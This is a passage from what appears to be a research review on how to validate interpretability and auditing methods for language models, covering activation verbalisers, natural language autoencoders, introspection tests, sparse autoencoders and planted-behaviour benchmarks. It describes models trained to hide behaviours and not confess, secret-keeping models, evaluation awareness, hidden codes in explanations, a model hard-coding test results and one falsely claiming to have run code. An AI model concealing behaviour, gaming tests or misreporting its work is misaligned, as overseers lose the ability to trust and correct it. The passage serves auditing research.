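| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |
| The activations of every token (LIT) | 0.64 |
| The text alone | 0.64 |
| A text reconstructed from the activations | 0.64 |

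With Ministral 8B, using the text alone gave a higher score than LIT (0.68 against 0.61), so these questions can't show that a verbaliser finds anything beyond the text. But LIT must have used the activations, because it had no other access to the text.

The averages for Llama were equal, but the scores differed by task. LIT was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a food's country (0.45 against 0.58). Its advantage on sports could come from extra information in the activations or from its training in short answers, since an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

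The second test checks whether the activations contain enough of the text to answer from. Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the layer-15 activations it produced. They gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore get LIT's score by recovering the text and answering from that, though this doesn't prove that LIT works this way. With only one activation, the reconstructions were poorer, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks. Patchscopes had an advantage because it produces one answer for each layer of the second model and is counted as correct if any of them is right.

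In the third test, Li and colleagues trained only the target, not the verbaliser, on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they used fantasy names and attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

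| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalisers did best when the answer could be inferred from the person's name. When given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, they produced answers that were closer to the original, stereotyped attributes than to the ones that model had learned.

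Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch, so that the verbaliser had learned the fantasy biographies and the target hadn't. LIT averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 in a related experiment where both models had learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbaliser that has learned them can sometimes guess correctly, and Li and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a faithful one should score zero here. But the score was about the same whether or not the target had learned the biographies, which is strong evidence that the answers came from the verbaliser.

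The zeros on the fantasy biographies are harder to interpret. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 on a larger version of these data, so there may have been little for a verbaliser to find.

### Changing the activations but not the text

A control can also keep the visible text the same and change the context it came from. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) include a benchmark test that checks whether an oracle's answers differ when it is given the activations of identical tokens from different contexts. For example, the words "so the answer must be 12" might end a problem about trains or one about cakes. An oracle that gives the same description both times is probably reading only the tokens. If the descriptions differ, the oracle is using the activations, but it may still be recovering the earlier text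 from them.

Changing the model instead of the context avoids this problem. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, a kind of planted structure. An ordinary oracle recovered the word well from copies trained to give hints when asked, even while those copies wrote controlled, uninformative text. So oracles can sometimes report information that isn't in the text, at least when training has left a strong trace of it.

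Running a verbaliser on activations from the wrong model shows how often it gives a particular answer by default. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models each trained on a different word. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the readings of models trained on other words. A high detection rate for "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than the same rate for a word that rarely appears by mistake. Repeated sampling can help judge a single answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement over 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. But samples may also agree because the verbaliser is repeating a default answer.

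Verbalisers can also miss concepts that are present in the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained new oracles on the activations of the models that keep a secret word, expecting these oracles to become specialists. When the target models were trained only on the secret-word task and were willing to give hints, the ordinary oracle named the word 94 per cent of the time. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35 per cent of the time, although a probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations. If a verbaliser doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the target lacks it.

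Some apparent misses result only from where the decision threshold is set. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time because it nearly always answered "No". When Bauer and colleagues compared the strength of its "Yes" and "No" responses, they got an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5).

Few results show that activations are more useful than text. Karvonen and colleagues tried an oracle on one description of the film *Her*, written by Qwen3-8B, that contained three factual errors. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B about its own statements worked about as well.

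Bauer and colleagues report a better result on predicting why Qwen3-8B is about to revise its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50, overtaking a text-only baseline somewhere beyond 20. But the baseline was a copy of Qwen3-8B without the oracle's special training. In an early trial, a model trained in the same way on text did about as well as the oracle, although Bauer and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence. A fair text-only baseline needs the same training as the verbaliser.

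### The round trip through text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation $\hat{h}$. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

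$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the target. They first train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and this training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to accurate reconstructions. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

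A good reconstruction proves that the text carries information about the activation, but the text can still be false, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. In an invented example, a verbaliser writes "a recipe for bread" whenever the passage is about tax law. If the reconstructor has learned that this phrase means tax law, the reconstruction score doesn't drop.

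*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's best guesses and the other from deliberately false statements. The final FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims to be plausible, compared with 0.7 per cent for the second. The false statements weren't a pure null, because they usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Even so, the experiment shows that an NLA can score almost as well with about a tenth as many plausible claims.

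Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims. Dingeto used a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and rescaled its reconstruction score so that 0 is the similarity to mismatched activations and 1 is perfect:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h},h) - \text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

The NLA scored 0.84. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how far the score fell. It fell by more than 0.05 for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28 per cent of the time. The score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

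Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces false claims, and they ran several checks of their own. With Opus 4.6, claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. All these checks concern claims about the input text, which a judge can compare with the text itself, and can't be used on claims about what the model is thinking.

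They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the exact wording and order don't carry much hidden information. But these changes preserve what an explanation claims, so this check would miss a code made of false statements. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data, where the truth was known, by replacing the reconstructor with one trained independently. The false statements then mattered much less to the score, while the true ones mattered as much as before.

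Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA explanations recover known facts about a passage, such as a user's occupation, and found that results improved during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests can compare one NLA with another but can't show that the explanations contain information that isn't in the text.

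Their controls for evaluation awareness are more informative. They checked whether Opus 4.6 internally represents that it is being tested, even when it doesn't mention this. They generated explanations of the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these the model never mentioned a test. The same method flagged 2 of 50 control transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 controls, the true rate for ordinary coding work could be as high as 14 per cent, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5 per cent may not differ from ordinary use.

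The rate also went up or down as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These results support the claim that the NLA responds to this representation. They don't rule out that it is partly responding to the text, because realistic prompts are different texts and a steered model may write different responses. Giving the same transcripts to a reader without access to the activations would help measure how much can be inferred from the text alone.

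### A model's reports on its own activations

A model can also put its own activations into words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, another Anthropic study, Lindsey (2025) added vectors that represent concepts to Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it detected an injected "thought". To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

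Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, which makes a false positive rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. Injections didn't make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 out of 100.

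The low false positive rate depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. Its answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injection trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever the injected concept was.

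Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not be introspecting, since injecting a concept makes the model more likely to talk about it anyway. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was at later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong ones. So in these models, detecting an injection is weak evidence that the model can identify the injected concept. It is unknown whether this applies to Claude.

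Their other controls also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better settings, where this problem was small, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so some evidence of detection remains, but much less than the zero false positives suggest.

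*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. When the only other option was no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often classified this as an injected thought. That might have been the best available answer, so the researchers added "altered text" as a third option. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two interventions apart. They may be detecting that something is odd without distinguishing an odd prompt from an odd internal state.

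Singh and colleagues also applied a text-only baseline to experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings generally predicted the labels as well as the models did.

### Controls for any such method

1. **Give a model the text alone.** Use the same question and, if the verbaliser had special training, equivalent training on text.
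2. **Reconstruct the text from the activations** and answer from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the verbaliser, the result doesn't require anything beyond the text.
3. **Give the two models different knowledge,** in both directions. Use a probe to check that the target's knowledge is present in the activations.
4. **Insert the wrong activations.** Try activations from another text, from another model reading the same text, and random vectors of the same length. Count how often each answer appears anyway.
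5. **Check for misses** with concepts that a probe can find in the same activations.
6. **Change single claims in a round trip,** and score the text with an independently trained reconstructor.
7. **For self-reports, vary the question and the intervention.** Include trials with no injection, random vectors, altered prompts, and absurd questions in the same format. Score detection separately from naming the concept.

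## Planting known structure and measuring what is recovered

A pipeline that never reports a finding passes every null test, and real pipelines can come close to this. Under Liu's 5 per cent rule, GPT-6.1 Sol gave no false positives, which would be a perfect score on null tests alone, but it found only 6 per cent of the signals Liu had planted.

Researchers have planted structure in synthetic data, in networks built to run a known algorithm, in language models trained to have a hidden behaviour, and in simulated environments whose agents follow set rules.

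### Synthetic data

Anthropic's Clio is a pipeline for finding out what people use Claude for without anyone reading their conversations. A language model summarises the topic of each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a language model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Nobody knows the true mix of topics in private conversations, so Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) tested the pipeline on artificial ones. They divided broad categories into narrower topics and generated 19,476 chats about these in several languages. They gave Clio only the chats, and it assigned 94 per cent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

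This is good evidence that Clio can measure common topics, although a chat generated to fit a category is probably easier to classify than most real ones. It is weaker evidence about rare patterns, such as the network of automated spam accounts that Tamkin and colleagues also found with Clio. If a hypothetical 20 of the synthetic chats had come from such a network, Clio could have missed them all and lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test of whether a pipeline finds rare patterns therefore needs to plant some and score them separately.

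Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have trouble with rare structure. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with frozen random baselines on real activations, and ran another experiment on artificial activations with known features.

1. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions. These were the true features.
2. They generated each activation vector as $x = \sum_i b_i c_i f_i$, where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features were active at a time.
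3. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, to match the truth.
4. For each true feature, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity. A similarity above 0.8 is a close match.

In the simpler setting, all the features were equally common. In the more realistic one, the most common feature could be active in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

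| Type of SAE | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, common and rare features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the simpler setting. In the realistic setting, all four types explained about 71 per cent, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. The best type could not have been identified from variance explained alone.

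In the realistic setting, nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. The most common 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all activity, which helps to explain how an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly everything else. This imbalance also makes the low recovery rates a little less serious, because they count a feature active once in 300,000 samples the same as one active all the time. But rarity can't explain the failures in the simpler setting, where TopK's near-perfect score shows that the features could be recovered from the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it has to use the same number of features for every sample, which leaves training less room to find a different solution.

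In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger set of artificial activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They scored each SAE feature by its F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so a linear method can find nearly all of this information in the activations. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the SAEs had no labels and only 4,096 features each, but without it we couldn't tell how close 0.88 was to the best possible score.

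Matryoshka SAEs performed best in that study but came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on the same benchmark. The two groups used different training settings and measured recovery differently, so a detection rate means little unless the paper states what counted as a detection.

An experimenter can also use planted features to test the score itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a set of SAEs that includes a perfect one, built from the true features, and three damaged ones. Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights, and the third has its directions shuffled. If the perfect SAE doesn't score well above the damaged ones, the score isn't measuring recovery.

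### Networks with a known algorithm

Artificial activations don come from a network that computes anything. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the experimenter knows the network's algorithm exactly. One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with a 1, and then an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, averages the marks. Two other layers do nothing but are required by the architecture. An interpretability method should find the two working parts and assign no function to the idle layers, so a single network can test for both misses and false positives.

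Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has dimensions reserved for it. A method might succeed on them only because of this neat layout.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, with the same kind of activation swaps used to test causal abstraction.

1. Assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network.
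2. Replace that component's value with its value from another input, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. Train the network to give the algorithm's answer.
3. Replace the value of a component that has no assigned step. Train the network to keep its answer unchanged.
4. Train the network to give correct answers on ordinary inputs as well.

The third step was new. Networks trained without it behaved correctly under the swaps in step 2, but their unassigned components still affected the output, so the planted algorithm didn't fully describe what the networks computed. Any test that uses planted structure has this risk, because the experimenter's description of the structure can be wrong.

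With the third step, the weights resembled those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than compiled weights did. Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. But the planting may have influenced this ranking, because the networks had unusually small gradients, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may have been small because training continued until the networks passed every swap. One gradient-based method still did about as well as ACDC, so the small gradients didn't prevent all such methods from doing well.

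These networks each perform one small task. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) offers a compromise between these toy networks and real language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 units in each feed-forward layer to be active at once. The experimenter knows exactly which vectors a layer has added together, though not what they mean. An SAE trained on one layer's output recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The transcoder had an advantage because it had almost the same form as the layer and the same number of units, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. It may do less well on ordinary layers.

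### The Donkey Kong transistor

Engineers have built many complicated systems that they fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied one of them, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it with methods neuroscientists use on brains. The correct description of how the chip works is in textbooks: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, does some arithmetic and stores the result.

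In one experiment they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game happened to need, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also sorted the transistors into types by their wiring. Some of these types matched real functions, such as holding a stored value, but they did not show how the chip works as a whole.

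No null comparison would have shown that the "Donkey Kong transistor" was a misinterpretation. The simulated chip is deterministic, so removing that transistor stops the game every time, and the effect is causal. Only someone who already knows how the chip works would easily see that the interpretation was wrong even though the measurement was correct.

Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one physical type of transistor, no randomness, and no part that an experimenter can't reach. The difficulty of the task is a better objection to their test than these differences. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a game. They also didn't score the readings against a fixed key, so the conclusion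 that the methods failed is partly a judgement.

### Language models with a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one in each copy. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another is inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

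The pipeline under test was an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model rated at least one guess correct. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| The investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
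| Chat, plus many generated prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. SAEs helped little overall, although on one model they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

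A tool can also produce the right evidence without leading to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Experimenters should therefore score each stage of a pipeline separately, to tell whether a miss came from the evidence or from its interpretation.

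The ten guesses make these rates hard to interpret on their own. "It flatters the user" is a natural guess about any chatbot, and ten such guesses could match a planted behaviour by luck. Running the same agent on an unmodified Llama and checking its guesses against all 14 behaviours would show how often this happens. The average also depends on which behaviours are included. With ordinary chat, the agent found the model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

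A planted behaviour may also fail to take hold. All the Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model did, but AuditBench also includes smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of these in November, and only seven clearly showed the documented behaviour. A pipeline that reported nothing unusual about the other six would have been scored as missing six behaviours under the answer key.

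Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a planted behaviour. They asked auditing agents to find the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, and agents with an NLA succeeded more often than those without one. This test is closer to what users need than a reconstruction score is, but it covered only one misaligned model.

### Simulated environments with known rules

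Testing a pipeline on agent logs requires planting structure suited to them, such as a rule for how two agents interact. A simulation can include such a rule, but other parts of the simulation can hide it. *HBEE* (2026) describes a simulated organisation of language-model agents, one of which is a mole. A check for signs of the mole's planted disposition failed in 23 of 40 runs. From the fiftieth turn, the scenario made every agent reply in a fixed format, which left little room for any disposition to show.

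Luo and Peng (2026) provide a good model for the design in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*. To learn whether agents pass a test by reasoning or by finding the answer somewhere, they ran each task in three versions: without the answer, with the correct answer available, and with a wrong answer in the same place. Comparing the first two shows the total effect of making the answer available. Comparing the last two shows whether success depends on the answer being correct, because nothing else about the source changes. In one set of experiments, the difference was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points.

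The same idea works for interpretation pipelines. With a planner and a coder, for example, the planted rule might be that after a failed test the coder waits for a message from the planner before editing again.

1. **Choose the rule.** Specify the trigger, the agent and the action, and decide in advance which readings will count as correct. "The coder becomes cautious after failures" might earn half a mark. Build the rule into the environment's code, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt.
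2. **Make paired worlds.** Use the same tasks, models, names and random seeds in both. In the second world, let the coder wait just as often, but at moments that have nothing to do with the tests. Otherwise the pipeline could tell the worlds apart by counting pauses.
3. **Add decoys.** Put other regularities into both worlds, such as longer messages from the coder after a failed test. A pipeline that reports only the decoy has found something true but has missed the rule.
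4. **Vary the strength.** Let the coder follow the rule with probability $s$, and otherwise wait with some base probability $b$.
5. **Check that the rule shows.** Count how often the coder waits after failed and passed tests, and run an ordinary statistical test for the difference.
6. **Hide the key.** Store the rules where neither the pipeline nor the scorer can read them, and remove any trace of them from file names, prompts and comments in the code. Don't adjust the pipeline on the worlds that will test it.
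7. **Score and plot.** Score the readings blind, and plot the detection rate against $s$, including $s = 0$.

The formula for step 4 also gives the settings for the second world. After a failed test the coder waits with probability

$$P(\text{wait} \mid \text{failed}) = s + (1-s)\,b,$$

and after a passed test with probability $b$, so the difference is $s(1-b)$. With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the coder waits after 60 per cent of failed tests and 20 per cent of passed ones. If 30 per cent of tests fail, it waits after $0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 20 = 32$ per cent of all tests. In the second world it should therefore wait after 32 per cent of tests, whatever the result.

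Step 5 has the same purpose as the probes in SynthSAEBench. At $s = 0.1$ the coder waits after 28 per cent of failed tests and 20 per cent of passed ones. In a log with 30 failed and 70 passed tests, that difference is less than one standard error, so no reader could find the rule reliably, and missing it shouldn't count against the pipeline.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter writes 30 different rules and plants each one at four strengths, with $b = 0.2$. The worlds without a rule are the matched ones from step 2. The experimenter runs the pipeline on every log.

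| Strength $s$ | Difference in behaviour | Rule reported | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 0 points | 2 of 30 | 7% | 2–21% |
| 0.25 | 20 points | 5 of 30 | 17% | 7–34% |
| 0.5 | 40 points | 13 of 30 | 43% | 27–61% |
| 0.75 | 60 points | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 1 | 80 points | 28 of 30 | 93% | 79–98% |

The first row gives the false positive rate and the others give detection rates. The pipeline finds strong rules fairly reliably, but at a strength of 0.25 it reports the rule hardly more often than in worlds without it. A single detection rate of 80 per cent would have hidden this difference. If the pipeline reports no rule in a real log, the user can tentatively rule out a strong one but can't conclude anything about weak ones.

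The intervals are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 24 of 30 rules, $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and $z^2/n \approx 0.128$. The centre is $0.864/1.128 \approx 0.766$ and the half-width is $0.157/1.128 \approx 0.139$, so the interval runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. The familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly when $\hat{p}$ is near 0 or 1. If the pipeline found all 30 rules, that formula would give 100 to 100 per cent, whereas Wilson's would give 89 to 100.

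Thirty cases are too few for fine comparisons. Suppose a second pipeline finds 20 of the same 30 rules, missing five that the first found and finding one that the first missed. If the pipelines were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22 per cent of the time.

The interval also assumes 30 independent cases. Thirty logs of one rule would show how well the pipeline finds that rule, but the result might not apply to other rules. The experimenter should count the wrong rules in each reading too, because a pipeline that lists 50 possible rules for every log will often include the right one.

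### Whether planted structure is like natural structure

The main objection to all these tests is that planted structure may be easier to find than natural structure, or different in kind. AuditBench provides evidence for this. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from how the researchers planted and concealed them.

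A tool may detect traces of the training that planted a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. When the investigator had the model that favours Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which came from the training data used to plant the behaviour. A preference that arose by accident might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may make their models easier to audit.

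Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a lower-bound test. It satisfies by construction the assumption SAEs depend on, that features are directions, so an SAE that fails there has little hope on a real model, though passing would prove much less. This argument is sound only if the artificial case is easier in every relevant way, which is hard to establish. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only have made their synthetic test harder, but it was already unusually hard in one respect, because its features were close together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

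Experimenters can also check whether methods behave the same way on planted and natural structure. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in real language models, such as SAEs that reconstruct activations very well but have poor features. When Gupta and colleagues removed the parts of each network that ACDC rejected, the accuracy of their own networks changed more like that of ordinarily trained networks than the accuracy of compiled networks did. Such agreement makes the planted cases more credible, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

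The most direct reply is to test the pipeline on natural behaviours already found by other means. Kane and colleagues did this by training a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form should pick it up faster. They first tried the method on five behaviours planted in Qwen3-8B, which appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten ways of provoking the models failed to distinguish them from controls, but the training method distinguished all five.

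They then tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Earlier researchers had discovered this through a large search of prompts, which found no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. Training 5 per cent of the adjustable weights produced the false claims 64 per cent as strongly as training all of them, while the figure for the other two behaviours was zero. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which expresses distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

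These results are encouraging, but they cover only two natural behaviours. The best share of weights to train also varied. It was 3 to 10 per cent for most of the planted behaviours, but 15 to 25 per cent when the researchers compared Gemma with the other models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to guess which share to trust.

Experimenters can also plant structure in real records, as Rewolinski and colleagues did when they put simulated outcomes into real tables. In a real agent log, the experimenter could lengthen the coder's pauses after failed tests and leave everything else unchanged. This works for timing, but planting a pattern in what the coder wrote is much harder, because the experimenter would also have to rewrite every later message that depends on the changed text.

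## Testing stability across prompts, seeds, samples and models

A stability test repeats an interpretation after changing something that shouldn't matter. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter is hard, because some may reveal something real.

| Change | How to make it | What a different reading may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Run the same prompt again, or retrain the SAE from other initial weights | Chance decided part of the reading |
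| Prompt wording | Paraphrase the instructions | Chance, unless the paraphrase changed the question |
| Examples shown | Draw another sample from the same pool | Too few examples, or a feature with several uses |
| Reader model | Use another model of similar ability | One model knows something that the other doesn't |
| Scorer model | Score the same readings with another model | An unreliable score, though the reading may be fine |
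| Corpus | Take the examples from another kind of text | The feature may respond to different things in different texts |

Of these four changes, only a change of seed should never affect how a feature is interpreted. A feature may respond to legal phrases in court records and to licence notices in source code, so interpretations based on the two samples could differ and both be correct. The experimenter should therefore write down in advance which changes should not affect the interpretation, and make one change at a time.

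A different test is to retrain the system under study. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained the same text classifiers with ten different seeds and compared which words mattered most to each decision. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between seeds. The interpretation method may have been unreliable, but the retrained classifiers may also have learned to rely on different words, so an interpretation of one trained network may not apply to another trained with a different seed.

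### Three measures

Suppose a pipeline gives each of several features a score, and the experimenter repeats the scoring under several conditions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score in all conditions, and 0 if one feature's scores vary as much across conditions as the scores of different features do. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

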